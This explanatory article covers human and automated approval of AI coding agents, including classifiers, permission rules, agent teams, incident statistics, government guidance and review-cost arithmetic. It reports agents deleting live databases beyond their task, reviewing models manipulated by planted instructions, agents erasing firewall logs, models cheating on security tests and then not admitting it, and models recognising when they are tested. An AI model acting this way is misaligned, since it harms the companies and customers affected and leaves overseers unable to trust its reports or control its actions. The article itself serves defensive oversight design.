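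In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. As evidence, it had run the classifier on the 1,053 commands from the experiment with paid testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). This is a little better than its score on the 52 overeager actions, probably because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real lapses are often ambiguous.

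Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also benefits if customers let agents run for longer, since longer runs use more of the model it sells.

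Even so, Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to the earlier post, auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. Merging a documentation fix and changing a live database may therefore need different approvers, even when the same agent does both.

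### What each approver catches and misses

A person approving an agent's actions can use information that isn't in the system. An engineer may refuse a restart that looks safe because they know that a colleague is halfway through a migration or that an important customer has a demonstration that afternoon. But people miss problems when requests are frequent, technical or nearly always harmless.

A human reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent, because the agent often supplies the explanation of what its action will do. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane for permission and repeated its guess that only staging would be affected, he might have agreed. An approval prompt is safer if ordinary software looks up which system the command will reach and displays the answer, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's description.

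A fixed rule is the most dependable approver for actions its author anticipated, but it can't recognise a dangerous action that nobody listed. It is a good second check because its errors don't follow from the agent's reasoning. The same human mistake can still cause both the rule and the agent to fail. For example, if a developer forgets that a certain server is live, both the agent's instructions and the rule will probably omit that server.

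Approval fatigue can also weaken rules, because tired people write them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people can write better rules if the choices are in plain language. In the study, 113 participants without a software background each supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved every action individually, and another relied on a model. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending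 money and deleting things.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved everything individually and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. A rule that only refers the decision to a person therefore has all the weaknesses of a human approver.

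People who approved every action did at least as well as the model in this study, but did far worse in Anthropic's experiment. This is probably because Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, about things anyone can understand, like payments and messages, while Anthropic's testers saw far more prompts, about technical commands. Human approval may work well when requests are few and clear, and a pipeline's designers can try to make them so.

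A second model has some of the strengths of both people and rules. It can judge a case that no rule mentions, and in Anthropic's experiment it was as strict late in a session as early on. It also misses some of the agent's mistakes. An overeager agent usually goes too far because it reads a vague request as broad permission, and the classifier tends to fail when it reads the request the same way. If both models come from the same company, as in auto mode, similar training may make this more likely. Reviewing models can also be manipulated by planted instructions, as GitInject showed.

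Even a person and a model can make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they refused only six. Presumably some of the commands looked harmless to both. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

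Two approvers are much more useful if they check different things. A fixed rule could block actions that must never happen, and a model could judge the ordinary ones. People would then have time to examine the rare changes that depend on knowledge of the business. Somebody also has to make sure that no action can go through without approval, as happened at AWS when the two-person rule didn't apply to Kiro.

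### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that using several reviewing models instead of one is not a reliable way to make agents more careful. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less with two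 less capable ones.

Stronger models aren't always worse in teams. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from one agent's behavior or from the team's results on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. They therefore noticed fewer harmful results, and when they did, they were less likely to try to fix them. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation fits the news task less well.

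Letting the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Each measure helped by itself, but less consistently. The document apparently made agents more cautious without making them test more, while the safety lead did get the whole program tested.

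The study covers only Claude models, and none of its tasks involves deploying software. But pipelines divide work in a similar way. If one agent writes a patch, another reviews it and a third releases it, each can do its own job properly while none checks whether the new version works for customers. Assigning an agent to check the final result takes little effort and seems worth trying before adding another reviewer. The agent would still need permission to stop the release.

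Approvals can also go wrong when an agent hands part of its work to a helper, because the helper receives the instruction as if it came from the user. A classifier that watches only the helper could then conclude that a person had authorised an action the first agent chose by itself. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over, and checks the helper's actions again when the work comes back.

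### Unreviewed merges and reported outages

Experiments can show that approvers miss things, but not how often this leads to an outage in a real company. The 31.3% rise in merges without review, which paddo cited, comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). The increase is relative, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. The share of merges without review could have risen from 10% to about 13%, or from 2% to about 2.6%, which would be much less alarming.

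Faros used records from developers' tools, so its figures don't depend on anyone's memory. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. AI use has grown so fast that the high-use quarters were probably the later ones for most teams. Other changes over the two years, such as layoffs or a new product, could therefore look like effects of AI.

The report's most dramatic number is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. Faros takes this to mean that the probability of an incident after each merge has more than tripled, but a ratio of two totals doesn't show that any particular merge caused an incident. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the report's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merges per developer by 16.2%, which would raise the ratio by only about 36% if the number of developers stayed the same. Faros may have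 measured these metrics at different companies, since it needed data from only six to report a metric.

The surveys are weaker evidence because they record what managers believe. New Relic (2026) commissioned the survey in which 78% of leaders reported more incidents. The respondents were 200 American technology leaders, all with a say in buying software. The survey's web page, New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), gives the result as "78% more incidents", which is a different claim, because 78% of leaders could report an increase even if each of their companies had only one extra incident a year.

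*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an October article for the magazine LeadDev, covers a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these leaders, 81% said they had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. They estimated their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code. The survey doesn't show how many incidents the same companies would have had without AI. Most large companies have some outages in six months, and once AI helps to write most of the code, most outages will have some link to it.

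All of these companies sell products meant to address the problems they report. In New Relic's survey, 96% of respondents said the kind of monitoring the company sells was very or extremely important. Undo, a debugging company, ran the survey that LeadDev covered and found that engineers spend too long debugging. Qodo, which sells code review, concludes in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) that review hasn't kept pace. Faros sells a platform for measuring engineering work.

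Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, finds it persuasive that organisations with competing commercial interests have reached similar results. But these organisations compete for the same worried customers, and all of them gain if people think AI-written code is causing trouble, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests were opposed.

DORA, a long-running research programme at Google Cloud, is more convincing on this point, because Google sells AI coding tools and has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was still associated with less stable software delivery, although teams with strong automated tests and fast feedback did better (Google Cloud, 2025). Faros disputes the second finding, because its own data show the same decline at companies with good engineering practices.

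DORA's result is also a correlation between survey answers. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA as saying that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. According to TechTarget, DORA measures these differences in standard deviations, so they can't be converted into a number of outages.

DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) helps companies estimate whether AI tools will pay off and warns them to expect initial instability. In its sample calculation, the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6%, which costs a fictional company $344,000 in downtime. That rise is an assumption, not a measured effect of AI (InfoQ, 2026).

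LinearB, another vendor of engineering metrics, did separate agents' changes from people's in its analysis of 2.7 million pull requests. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* (2026) reports that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review. At the best-performing companies, 79% of agents' changes were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. The figures don't cover outages. One reason for the delays is that an agent's change may have no owner to press for a review, like the problems that nobody fixed in Srinivasan's teams.

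Together, the data make it fairly likely that heavy AI use goes along with more strain on reviewers and less stable software. They can't show that agents caused more outages. To test that, researchers would have to record which changes an agent made or merged by itself, trace each outage to its cause, and compare the results with those for human changes of similar size and risk.

In Faros's data, agents independently opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, so those changes are unlikely to explain much of the rise in incidents. Code that developers produced with AI and then submitted themselves is a more likely source. The data could also miss the most serious cases. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database without opening a pull request.

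## What to settle before an agent may act

A team has to decide which actions an agent should be able to take before choosing who approves them, because the first decision can make later work unnecessary. If a script can do the job instead of an agent, the team doesn't have to worry about prompt injection. Similarly, there is no need for anyone to approve database deletions if the agent has no way to perform them.

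Suppose a company wants an agent to merge routine package upgrades and delete test databases that nobody uses any more. The company should ask, roughly in this order, whether it needs a model, what the agent may change, who can write the text it reads, which actions someone can undo, what will check the agent independently, how to stop it, what to log, and who is responsible for the result.

Governments have begun to publish advice on the same questions. The fullest documents are the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NIST, the US standards agency, is still developing its own advice.

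### Whether to use a model, and what it may change

A script can list every test database that has had no connection for 90 days. A model could help work out who created each database and write to them. Upgrades need a model more often, because a new version may break code in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

The six cyber agencies suggest asking whether the task should exist at all. If every test database expired after 30 days unless someone renewed it, no one would need to clean up old ones.

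If the company wants an agent, it should list what the agent's credentials allow, including anything that a permitted action sets off. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. This is a reasonable upper limit, but an agent should start with far fewer permissions. Kiro had its operator's permissions, which the rule allows, and it deleted a live system.

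The agent also shouldn't be able to change the information that its limits depend on. If it may delete only databases labelled "test" but can edit the labels, it can delete any database by relabelling it. The cyber agencies say agents must not change their own privileges, and a team should extend this to labels, lists of owners and anything else that a permission rule depends on.

Permissions can go out of date too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking a permission only when the agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. The system can also change without an attacker, as it can when an approval is delayed during an outage, so permissions have to be checked at each request.

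### Who can write what the agent reads

Someone should write down who can edit each source the agent reads. The upgrade agent will read release notes, which outsiders write, and the cleanup agent will read database descriptions, which any employee can write.

IMDA rates the open web as a higher risk than a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain. The distinction is useful, but internal pages often contain outside text. If a support worker pastes a customer's email into the company wiki, an agent that reads only the wiki still reads text written by someone outside the company.

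The framework therefore also recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every workflow to see where untrusted data can travel. Cline's map would have needed an arrow from the triage agent to the shared cache and another from the cache to the nightly release. Identifying those connections takes someone who knows the platform well, and a diagram of only the agent's official inputs and outputs would miss them.

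If the agent has to read text written by strangers, the company can remove its direct access and have a separate component check and carry out its requests, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does.

### Undoing an action and checking it independently

PocketOS got its data back, but Crane hadn't known whether or when that would happen. Before a team calls an action reversible, it should test undoing it and record the time and cost.

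A team can make some actions easier to reverse. If the company keeps a copy of each deleted database for 30 days, and an engineer has restored one and timed it, deletion is much less risky. The copies take up some storage, and this doesn't work for data that the company must legally erase promptly.

A check is independent if it could still be right when the agent is wrong, which usually means it uses different information. For example, the database server's record of the last connection is independent of an agent's claim that a database is unused. IMDA suggests prompting the agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions. This takes little effort and may catch careless mistakes, but an agent that misread the instructions can easily misread them again.

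Asking the agent afterwards whether it behaved is also a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers or getting around network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models admitted the cheating and accepted that it was wrong in fewer than half of cases when researchers questioned them. Hard security puzzles give a model more reason to cheat than a package upgrade does, so the rates may not carry over.

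The cyber agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This is good advice, and it is a reason not to let an agent's risk ratings of its own pull requests determine which ones a person sees.

They also recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by several agents plus a person for high stakes. The evidence for using agents as checks is less encouraging. Srinivasan's teams of agents did less testing than a single agent did, and Anthropic's classifier tended to misread vague requests in the same way as the agent it was checking. A fixed rule would often be a better check than a second model.

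### Stopping the agent, keeping a log and naming someone responsible

The most dependable way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, because this works whatever the agent is doing. Someone should then check that the old credentials no longer work, which Cline neglected to do. Stopping the agent doesn't halt releases or deployments it has already started, so the person on duty also needs to know which ones to halt.

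NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for handling agents that get out of control. (The US government has required the term "super intelligence" for AI since September 2026.) The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but say it may also suit companies that deploy them.

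The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports two recommendations that would help almost any pipeline. The first is that operators should have a policy for shutting down an agent when it behaves badly or when its monitoring system fails. An agent that keeps working while its monitor is down is unsupervised. The second is that operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent.

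However, its definition of a "control incident" is too narrow for a software team. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the definition treats actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker asked for them. It would therefore probably cover the PocketOS deletion but not GitLost. The engineer on duty needs to stop the agent in both cases, and may not learn for hours which kind of incident it was.

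A log should let people reconstruct what happened without the agent's help. It should record each request the agent sent, the credential it used, the material it had read, the version of the model and the name of anyone who approved the action. A model's written reasoning is a useful addition but can't replace this record. In the AI Security Institute's tests, some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated.

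The agent must not be able to edit the log. The cyber agencies give an example in which someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person's approval before any request to delete logs is carried out.

The log is also much less useful if the agent borrows an employee's account. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten principles that NIST hopes to turn into practical instructions. In Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be temporary and revocable. If Kiro had been given such an identity, AWS could have applied its two-person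 rule to the agent even when an engineer started it.

Finally, a named person has to answer for what the agent does. IMDA divides the duties among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and advises companies to specify each supplier's responsibilities in their contracts. Dividing the duties is sensible for a large organisation, but each of the four groups may expect another to act. One person should have the authority to switch the agent off without asking permission, and someone should cover for them when they are away.

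### What the law requires

None of these documents is binding. The joint guidance and the American practices are recommendations. Singapore's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. NIST concedes that companies can't yet fully satisfy all ten of its identity principles with current standards and technology.

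The strictest statement in any of them comes from the cyber agencies, which say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out using AWS Ops Agent on any important system. But the same document recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The agencies probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, though they could have been clearer about when a company may move on to riskier ones.

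The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Most high-risk systems either are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. Software delivery isn't listed, so the duties normally don't apply to an agent that merges upgrades or deploys an online shop.

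There are some exceptions. Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity and water, so an agent with a safety role at a power company could count as high-risk. It also includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or evaluate their performance, so an agent that assigns bugs according to how fast each developer works might be high-risk, though the agent that fixes the bugs isn't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a company that may be covered should check the current dates.

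### When human review is worth its cost

For most pipelines, then, a company has to decide for itself which actions a person should review. A short calculation can help.

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and d the chance that automatic checks catch a wrong action. The chance that a wrong action gets past the checks is then p(1−d). If a reviewer catches a share q of those, and each would have caused a loss L, review saves p(1−d)qL per action on average. Review pays when this is more than r, the cost of one review:

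p(1−d)qL > r

Suppose 2% of actions are wrong, the checks catch 90% of those, the reviewer catches half of the rest, and a review costs $20. In 10,000 actions, 200 are wrong. The checks catch 180 and the reviewer catches ten of the remaining 20. Reviewing all 10,000 actions costs $200,000 and prevents ten mistakes, or $20,000 per mistake. So review pays only if a mistake would cost more than $20,000.

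The table applies this to a merge and to a database deletion. The loss figures are invented. The $480,000 is the cost of a wrong database change in the earlier example of a shop with a broken checkout.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Average loss per action without review | Average saving from review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge that a developer can revert | $500 | $1 | $0.50 | $20 |
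| Immediate deletion of a live database | $480,000 | $960 | $480 | $20 |
| Deletion that someone cancels within 48 hours | $2,000 | $4 | $2 | $20 |

Reviewing the merge would cost 40 times what it saves. Reviewing the immediate deletion is worthwhile, but the average loss would still be $480 per deletion, which is a lot to pay to save an engineer a few minutes. The calculation shows only whether to add a reviewer, and an agent may still be wrong to take an action even when it is reviewed.

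Delaying the deletion helps far more than reviewing it, provided somebody notices the mistake in time. If people notice only 90% of wrong deletions within the 48-hour delay, the average loss per mistake is $49,800, and review is again worth its cost. The company can do without review only if people notice more than about 96% of wrong deletions.

The inputs are uncertain. The 90% figure might be realistic for a merge, because tests run first, but a deletion usually has no test suite. With no automatic check, the threshold falls from $20,000 to $2,000.

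The value of q is also easy to overestimate, because the reviewer sees only the mistakes that the checks missed, which are probably the hard ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate the threshold would be about $73,500. Late in a session, when they refused only about 5%, it would be $200,000. A company that makes people review every $500 merge is therefore also weakening the reviews that matter, so each unnecessary review costs it more than $20.

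### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that mistakes occur at a steady rate, which isn't true of attacks. If an attack works only one time in 100 and the attacker can open 500 issues, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. The attacker can also look for changes that pass the tests and seem innocent to a reviewer, which pushes both d and q towards zero.

As q falls, the formula oddly implies that review is no longer worth $20. This is true of the review, but it doesn't justify letting the agent act alone. The company should instead remove either the attacker's access to what the agent reads or the agent's power to do damage.

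The formula is also unreliable when nobody can put a sensible upper limit on the loss. Suppose a bad release usually costs $10,000, but one in 100 bad releases lets thieves into customers' computers and costs $100 million. The average loss is then about $1 million. If the rate is one in 1,000 instead, the average is about $110,000. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

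Expected cost can mislead a company even when it is calculated correctly. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $20 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $20,000, but only the first can bankrupt a small firm. Much of the loss from a bad release also falls on customers, who had no say in the calculation. When an agent's actions could cause such losses, a company should decide the worst outcome it could accept and limit the agent's authority accordingly.

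### Errors over many steps

An agent that seems reliable at each step can still fail often over a long task. If a task has 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time with independent failures, it will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To get all 20 right 99% of the time, it would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each step.

Real failures are seldom independent. An agent that picks the wrong database in its first step may then carry out the other 19 steps perfectly on that database. But if each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance of a run with no mistakes is between 80% and 99%, however the failures are related. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is near the low end.

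A mistake also doesn't have to ruin the run, because a test may catch it and the agent may fix it. If the agent uses checks between steps to catch and fix 90% of mistakes, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the whole run about 98%. This is a good reason to run tests after each change instead of once at the end.

The length of the task also affects the review calculation. If a person reviews only the finished result, p must be the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Using 1% instead of 18% would set the review threshold at $40,000 when it should be about $2,200.

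### How many clean trials are enough

Before letting an agent act alone, a team will want evidence that its error rate is low. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. So the team needs about 3,000 trials without an error to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. If there is exactly one error, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

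Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. A hundred clean trials support an error rate below about 3%, which may be enough for merges that a developer can revert. Showing that a disaster would happen less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean trials. Testing can't provide that assurance, so it has to come from limits on the agent's authority.

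Collecting three thousand trials would take more than four months at the 650 merged pull requests a month that Anthropic reported for Spotify, and there may well be a newer model by then. At Stripe's 1,300 a week, it would take less than three weeks. But a merged change may still contain mistakes, so someone has to look for them and allow time for them to appear before counting the change as clean.

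The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Running one upgrade 3,000 times shows only that the agent can do that upgrade. If the agent fails only on repositories with an unusual build system, the team has to include enough of those to detect the failure. IMDA recommends repeated tests on varied data with small changes between runs, which helps cover such cases. However many trials the team runs on ordinary inputs, they show little about how the agent will handle an attacker who is looking for an unusual one.

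### Granting authority in stages

A team can gather much of this evidence from real work before giving the agent any authority. In a trial run, the agent receives live issues or alerts and records what it would do, while people carry on as before. The team then compares the agent's proposed actions with what people did. If the agent would have deleted a database that an engineer kept, the team investigates which decision was right.

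Once the agent and the engineer choose different actions, these trials can't show how the agent would have handled the consequences of its own choice, because only the engineer's is carried out. An agent may make a good first choice and then act rashly when it fails. A test system that the agent can change is better for studying this, although it will be less realistic in other ways.

Next, the team might let the agent request changes that a person approves, and later let it merge one kind of upgrade by itself in a few repositories. IMDA suggests limiting the first release by users, tools or systems, for example by starting with experienced staff or less important internal systems. The cyber agencies add that a team should be ready to take authority away after failures. This is easier if the team decides beforehand what counts as a failure, because people get used to an agent and make excuses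 for it.

Once people stop reviewing every action, they also stop measuring the error rate. The team can keep measuring it by carefully reviewing a random 5% of the agent's merges. A random sample is better for this than merges that look suspicious, because the worst mistakes may look ordinary.

An agent should go back to an earlier stage when it gets a new model, a new tool or substantially different instructions. The old results still show that the task is suitable for an agent, but they don't measure how well the changed agent does it. If the supplier allows it, the team should also keep the agent on an exact model version, so that an update doesn't change the model without the team noticing.

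Re-testing can reuse past conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that takes real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI tried it on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

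A pipeline team could do something similar by replaying last month's failed builds and alerts. Old cases are easy to replay, and the team already knows how they turned out. The OpenAI result concerns replies to users, though, so the 92% figure may not hold for agents that change systems.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a trial as in real use, but models can often tell when they are being tested. The Decoder describes OpenAI research in which a model, when asked whether it was in a test, recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time.

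This limits what a clean result means, although it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, or that it would have thought about them if nobody had asked. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 clean trials, only 120 trials would be left in which it didn't. Those 120 alone support an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.5%, which is 25 times higher than one in 1,000. They might also be unrepresentative, for example if they were the easiest cases.

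A model that tries to work out what a test is looking for may behave better or worse in the test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often do this. To the researchers' surprise, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So a team can reasonably use such tests to choose between two models, but the score isn't a reliable forecast of how often the chosen one will misbehave.

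Standard safety tests often use artificial or deliberately tricky questions, which are probably more likely than a routine package upgrade to make an agent suspect it is being tested. Trials on live work should arouse less suspicion because the issues and alerts are real, but the agent could still notice that its actions never take effect. Staged writes make this harder to notice, since the agent gets the same reply whether a later component carries out its request or discards it.

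Monitoring an agent in service can partly replace testing it beforehand, but monitoring may be getting harder too. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests of models that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A credential that lacks permission to delete a database restricts the agent equally well whether or not it thinks someone is watching.
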